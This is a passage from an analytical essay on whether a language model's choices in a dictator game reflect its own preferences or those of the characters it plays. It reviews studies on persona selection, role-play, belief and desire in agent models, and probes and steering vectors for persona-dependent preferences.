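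One of their experiments suggests that the assistant's preferences also affect text the assistant isn't supposed to write. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that offered one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss, and cut it off just before the result. Heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It favoured the task the assistant prefers across 50 versions of the message, some of which swapped heads and tails. With only pretraining, the model typically gave about even odds.

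A critic can reply that the default character isn't stable enough to have a preference of its own. Marks and colleagues don't claim that it is. In *The persona selection model*, they say that post-training produces a distribution over assistants, which the conversation then narrows further. The dictator game results fit this. In the study by Einwiller and colleagues, for example, changing the system prompt made several assistants more generous.

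People's choices also vary with wording, and we still say that people have preferences. It is more useful to compare how much the model's choices vary within the assistant role with how much they differ between roles. If the model's gifts ranged from $45 to $55 across a hundred ordinary assistant prompts, the $50 would describe its default well. If they ranged from $10 to $90, "the assistant's preference" would be the average of many different characters.

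A commenter on *the persona selection model* objected that most of the evidence could have been explained just as plausibly if the results had come out the other way. A co-author of the post replied that the opposite of the bird-name result would have been hard to explain. The commenter mostly conceded that example but still wanted surprising predictions made in advance. The same objection applies to choices about money. A considerate assistant might split $100 evenly, and a careful one might keep it, as Gemma 3 did in Cook and colleagues' game. The persona selection model gives a reason to attribute the choice to the assistant, but it doesn't predict what the choice will be.

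### Role-play with nobody behind it

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that a language model has no preferences behind the characters it plays. They distinguish these characters from the simulator, which is the network together with the software that samples its words. A character can appear to have beliefs and goals if the model plays it convincingly, but the simulator has none, "not even simulated versions". On this view, users who provoke a chatbot into making threats haven't uncovered its real nature, because it has no "true authentic voice".

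Shanahan and colleagues think that a chatbot keeps a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than settling on one. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, then tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user has it generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits, because it had never settled on one. A person who had thought of an object at the start would name the same one each time.

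Regenerating the answer wouldn't show whether giving $50 is the model's own preference, though. GPT-4o gave $50 in all 100 games. That consistency could reflect a commitment, or it could mean that only one answer fits the character of a helpful assistant, just as a model names Paris every time someone asks for the capital of France because only one answer fits the question.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a small demonstration of how a network can represent several points of view without any of them being its own. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia with three types of author. The first type believes one set of statements, the second believes a different set, and the third believes both sets, even where they contradict each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without labeling them by author.

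The articles the network then generated were mostly consistent with a single type of author (31% with the first, 33% with the second, and the remaining 36% only with the third). A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state partway through an article with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for the first type, the network produced that type's statements 89% of the time.

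This network contradicts itself from one article to the next, so it makes little sense to ask which statements it believes. Andreas concludes that such beliefs exist only for the individual authors that a network models in context. If we replace the authors with selfish and generous people, the same reasoning applies to preferences about money. The network would give $0 in one document and $50 in the next, and neither choice would reflect a preference of its own.

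The main weakness of this argument is that both works describe networks in which no character is favoured over the others. Shanahan and colleagues focus on the model before any fine-tuning, and Andreas's encyclopedia had equal numbers of each type of author. Developers of a chat model, however, deliberately favour one character. Post-training can also change more than what the assistant says, since the preference for the harmless task in the coin toss was missing from the pretrained version.

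A defender can answer that a network can favour a character without the character's point of view becoming its own. If Andreas had trained his network on thousands of extra articles by the first type of author, it would have written like that author more often, but it could still have imitated the others. Marks and colleagues explain the coin toss similarly, suggesting that the assistant's traits leak into other text while the network remains a neutral simulator. They also say that post-trained models usually behave like pretrained ones outside the chat format. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without that format, it continued the line as part of a computer file.

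However, they also offer a competing explanation, that the network itself has taken on preferences that mirror the assistant's. The coin toss fits both explanations, and they don't think the evidence settles which is right.

Whether a choice reflects the model's own preference matters more for some purposes than for others. Shanahan and colleagues accept that when role-play has real effects, for example through email, the difference between an agent that pretends to act for itself and one that really does starts to look moot. If a company lets an assistant settle refunds and it gives customers half of every disputed sum, the company loses the money either way. The assistant's choices are therefore worth studying whether or not they reflect its own preference.

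### What survives a change of role

A third approach is to look for what stays the same when the role changes. No published work seems to defend this as a definition of preference, but we ordinarily tell an actor's wishes from a character's this way. Marks and colleagues imagine an actor who has Hamlet argue for higher pay for actors. The speech doesn't fit Hamlet, so it is evidence about the actor. If the actor made the same plea in every part, we would be fairly sure that the wish was the actor's own.

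Some models do show behaviour like this. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given, outside the chat format, the beginning of a list of instructions for making anthrax, it changed the subject every time. In a smaller example, the Llama model that Zhang and colleagues told to be selfish still gave away 22% of the money on average. The studies of the Assistant Axis and of sparse autoencoders also found internal evidence suggesting that assigned roles keep some of the assistant's features.

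A high consistency score wouldn't be enough to show that a choice is the model's own preference, because any character the model plays can follow a stable rule. The same leaning would also have to appear across different characters.

Requiring a preference to survive a change of role seems too strict, because a model that follows instructions well could fail however strong its preference was. Someone who prefers tea will order coffee when playing a coffee drinker. If a model likewise set aside its own leaning whenever a prompt asked it to be someone else, it would not count as having a preference, while a model that played the role badly might.

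The requirement becomes more reasonable if we look for a consistent error instead of identical answers. Suppose a researcher knows how much several kinds of people really give. The model's answer in each role can then be written as

answer = (1 − w) × what such people give + w × what the assistant gives

where w measures how strongly the assistant's choice pulls on the others. If w were 0.2 and people gave $28 on average, the model would give $32.40 when playing them.

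In our case, the model gave $20, which is further from the assistant's $50 than the real average is, so w is about −0.36. But "typical" might mean the median person, not the average. In the illustrative group of 100 dictators that fits Engel's figures, the median gift is $2 out of $10, which would make $20 exactly right and w zero. Either way, the assistant's generosity doesn't seem to make the participant give more.

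But one role is too few to estimate w, and a positive value could also come from a mistaken belief about people. GPT-4 overestimated human generosity even when it only had to predict it. The researcher would therefore need to compare the model's choice in each of many roles with its prediction for the same kind of person.

### Measuring preferences across personas

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, provide the most direct evidence on how preferences change with the role a model plays. They repeatedly showed a model two tasks, such as solving a maths problem and writing a story, and had it choose which to complete. From these choices they calculated a score for each of 6,000 tasks, so that the model was more likely to choose the higher-scoring task in a pair. The study did not examine choices about money.

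They then looked for the scores inside the model. A probe is a simple formula that estimates something from a model's activations. Theirs was

estimated score = w · x + b

where x is the model's activation at the end of the task's text, w is a direction and b is a constant. (This w is unrelated to the pull in the last formula.) For Gemma-3-27B, the estimates had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual scores of tasks the probe hadn't seen. For Qwen-3.5-122B it was 0.94. Gilg and colleagues call w the preference vector.

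The researchers measured Gemma's preferences again under six personas: a mathematician, a strategist who craves influence, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty. The scores differed a great deal. No two of the seven sets of preferences, including the default assistant's, had a correlation above 0.51, and the correlation between Kross's and the assistant's was about −0.15.

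The probe, trained only on the assistant's choices, still worked to some extent on the other personas. Its estimates for Kross correlated at 0.24 with Kross's actual choices. If it had simply repeated the assistant's preferences, the correlation would have been negative. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on each persona and tested it on the other six. In all 42 cases, the probe did better than assuming the two personas liked the same tasks.

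They also steered Gemma by adding the preference vector to the text of one task and subtracting it from the other. Averaged over the six personas, the model chose the steered task about 5% of the time at the most negative setting and about 95% at the most positive. Steering could make Kross choose a helpful task over a harmful one, against the prompt, so the vector doesn't simply make the model obey its persona.

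Different personas in Gemma therefore seem to share part of the way the model represents how good an option is, but they can have opposite preferences. As the assistant, Gemma scored harmful replies 4.52 points below harmless ones. As Kross, it scored them 1.15 points above.

The study lends some support to treating the assistant's choices as preferences, because something inside the model evaluates the options and affects which one it picks. The default also seems stable, since adding the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." hardly changed the preferences Gemma showed with no prompt (a correlation of 0.975). However, the model makes the same kind of evaluation under other personas, so this doesn't make the assistant's choice more the model's own than the mathematician's.

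Gilg and colleagues also looked for signs of a single agent underneath all the personas. If the assistant were that agent, a probe's errors should be biased towards the assistant's preferences. The errors were biased mainly towards the persona used to train the probe. After the researchers removed that persona's influence, the errors resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the assistant's. This is what one would expect if there were no such agent, though a single direction may be too crude a tool to find one.

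Gilg and colleagues lean towards attributing preferences to a network's characters rather than to the network itself. They argue that something whose life can go well or badly probably needs broadly consistent preferences, which makes the characters better candidates for such a life than the network.

The assistant's probe accounted for only about 6% of the variation in Kross's preferences (a correlation of 0.24). Steering worked on Gemma but not on Qwen. The persona prompts also described what each character likes, sometimes in detail, whereas a prompt to be a typical participant doesn't specify what that participant likes.

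The researchers also trained a cruel character into Qwen instead of describing it in a prompt. A probe from the default assistant was then almost no use for predicting the cruel character's preferences (a correlation of −0.10). Perhaps a trained character is more separate from the others than a prompted one, and in a chat model the assistant is the trained character. But a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B with 11 trained characters found some sharing between characters, so the evidence is mixed.

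### The participant's answer as a belief about people

When a prompt tells the model to answer as a typical participant, its answer can be wrong about real participants. If the researcher reveals that people in this laboratory gave $35 on average, then the $20 was a poor answer and the model should revise it. The assistant has much less reason to change its $50, which wasn't an estimate of what people do. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, meaning that we revise beliefs to match the world but act to bring about what we prefer.

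Andreas defines an agent's beliefs and desires in a way that can be tested. A belief depends heavily on what the agent has observed, while a desire doesn't depend on those observations but strongly influences what the agent does. A researcher could tell the model that participants in earlier rounds gave $10, $30 or $50 on average, and ask for a choice under both the participant and assistant prompts. If the participant's gift followed these figures and the assistant's stayed near $50, the participant's gift would behave like a belief and the assistant's like a desire.

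Horton and colleagues come close to this view when they treat a mismatch with human choices as a flaw. A commenter on *The persona selection model* makes a related distinction between prediction and steering. A model that answers a moral dilemma as a human would is predicting people. With another prompt, it could just as easily predict the choices of fictional aliens.

If a model playing a participant simply reported its belief about what that person would do, it should give the same answer when asked to predict the person's choice, but the two answers often differ. In Ma's study, Llama 3.1 70B came closer to human patterns when it predicted a person's choice than when it played that person. Sun and Zhang found partly separate directions in a model for its own altruism and for the altruism it expects of others. Gilg and colleagues could steer a persona's choices with the same vector that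 steers the assistant's, so playing a person seems to involve the mechanism the model uses to choose.

That does not necessarily make the choice the model's own. People also imagine themselves in someone else's place to work out what that person would do, and the preference they arrive at is still the other person's. For example, in *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a model buy wireless headphones for a consumer. The prompt described the consumer, for instance as a consultant who travels a lot, but gave no budget. A second model then read the conversation with the seller and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

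The researchers wrote the descriptions to suggest six price levels between $50 and $500. On average, the estimate rose by $100 when the intended level rose by $100, but by only $21 when the prompt gave a secret budget and no description. The model's shopping choices therefore reflected the preferences of the described consumer. Its choices under the frugal profiles aren't evidence that the model itself likes cheap headphones, and for the same reason the $20 gift isn't evidence that it likes to keep $80.

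A more serious problem is that the argument may also apply to the assistant. On the persona selection model, the network produces the $50 by estimating what the assistant would do, so the $50 would be a belief as well. But an estimate of what typical participants would do can be wrong, because those people exist whatever the model answers. The assistant's choice exists only in the model's answers, so if the model estimates that the assistant would give $50 and then gives it, giving it makes the estimate true.

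The commenter who separated prediction from steering also pointed out that a prediction can steer once software acts on it. The $20 could become a real decision too, if a company let a simulated participant hand out its money. It would still come from a belief about people, but the recipients would get $30 less than if the assistant had decided.

### Verdicts on the $50 and the $20

| View | The $50 | The $20 | Result that would change the verdict |
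|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant is the default character | The assistant's own preference | A performance of someone else | The assistant's gifts vary as much between ordinary assistant prompts as between roles |
| Every answer is role-play | A character's choice | A character's choice | The leaning towards even splits also appears in text where no character is choosing |
| Only what survives a change of role counts | Not shown to be the model's own | Not shown to be the model's own | The model leans the same way in many roles, by more than its predictions about people explain |
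| The participant's answer is a belief | Possibly a preference | An estimate of what people do | The $20 stays the same when the prompt gives new figures for what people do |

On all four views, the $20 isn't the model's own preference, or at least nothing so far shows that it is. The dispute is about the $50. It can be called the model's preference if "the model" means the assistant character, but there is little evidence for that if "the model" means the network. "The assistant's preference" is the safer description because it doesn't require a decision about the network.

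A version of the coin toss could test whether the leaning extends beyond the assistant. The researcher would write a user's message in which heads means that $100 will be split evenly between two strangers and tails means that one of them gets everything, then cut it off before the result and have the model continue it. Using strangers leaves the assistant with nothing to keep or give away. If the chat model favoured the even split whichever side of the coin it was assigned to, and its pretrained version didn't, the strict role-play view would be harder to defend. But leakage from the assistant would remain a possible explanation, as it does for the original coin toss.

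A further test could also undermine the agreement about the $20. Suppose the model gave about $20 in nearly all of 30 more roles, including an unnamed player, a character in a story and a computer program, but its predictions for those roles varied much more. The $20 would then look like a leaning that the model keeps across roles rather than a belief about participants, and the $50 would look like a habit of the assistant's. Nobody seems to have run such a test.
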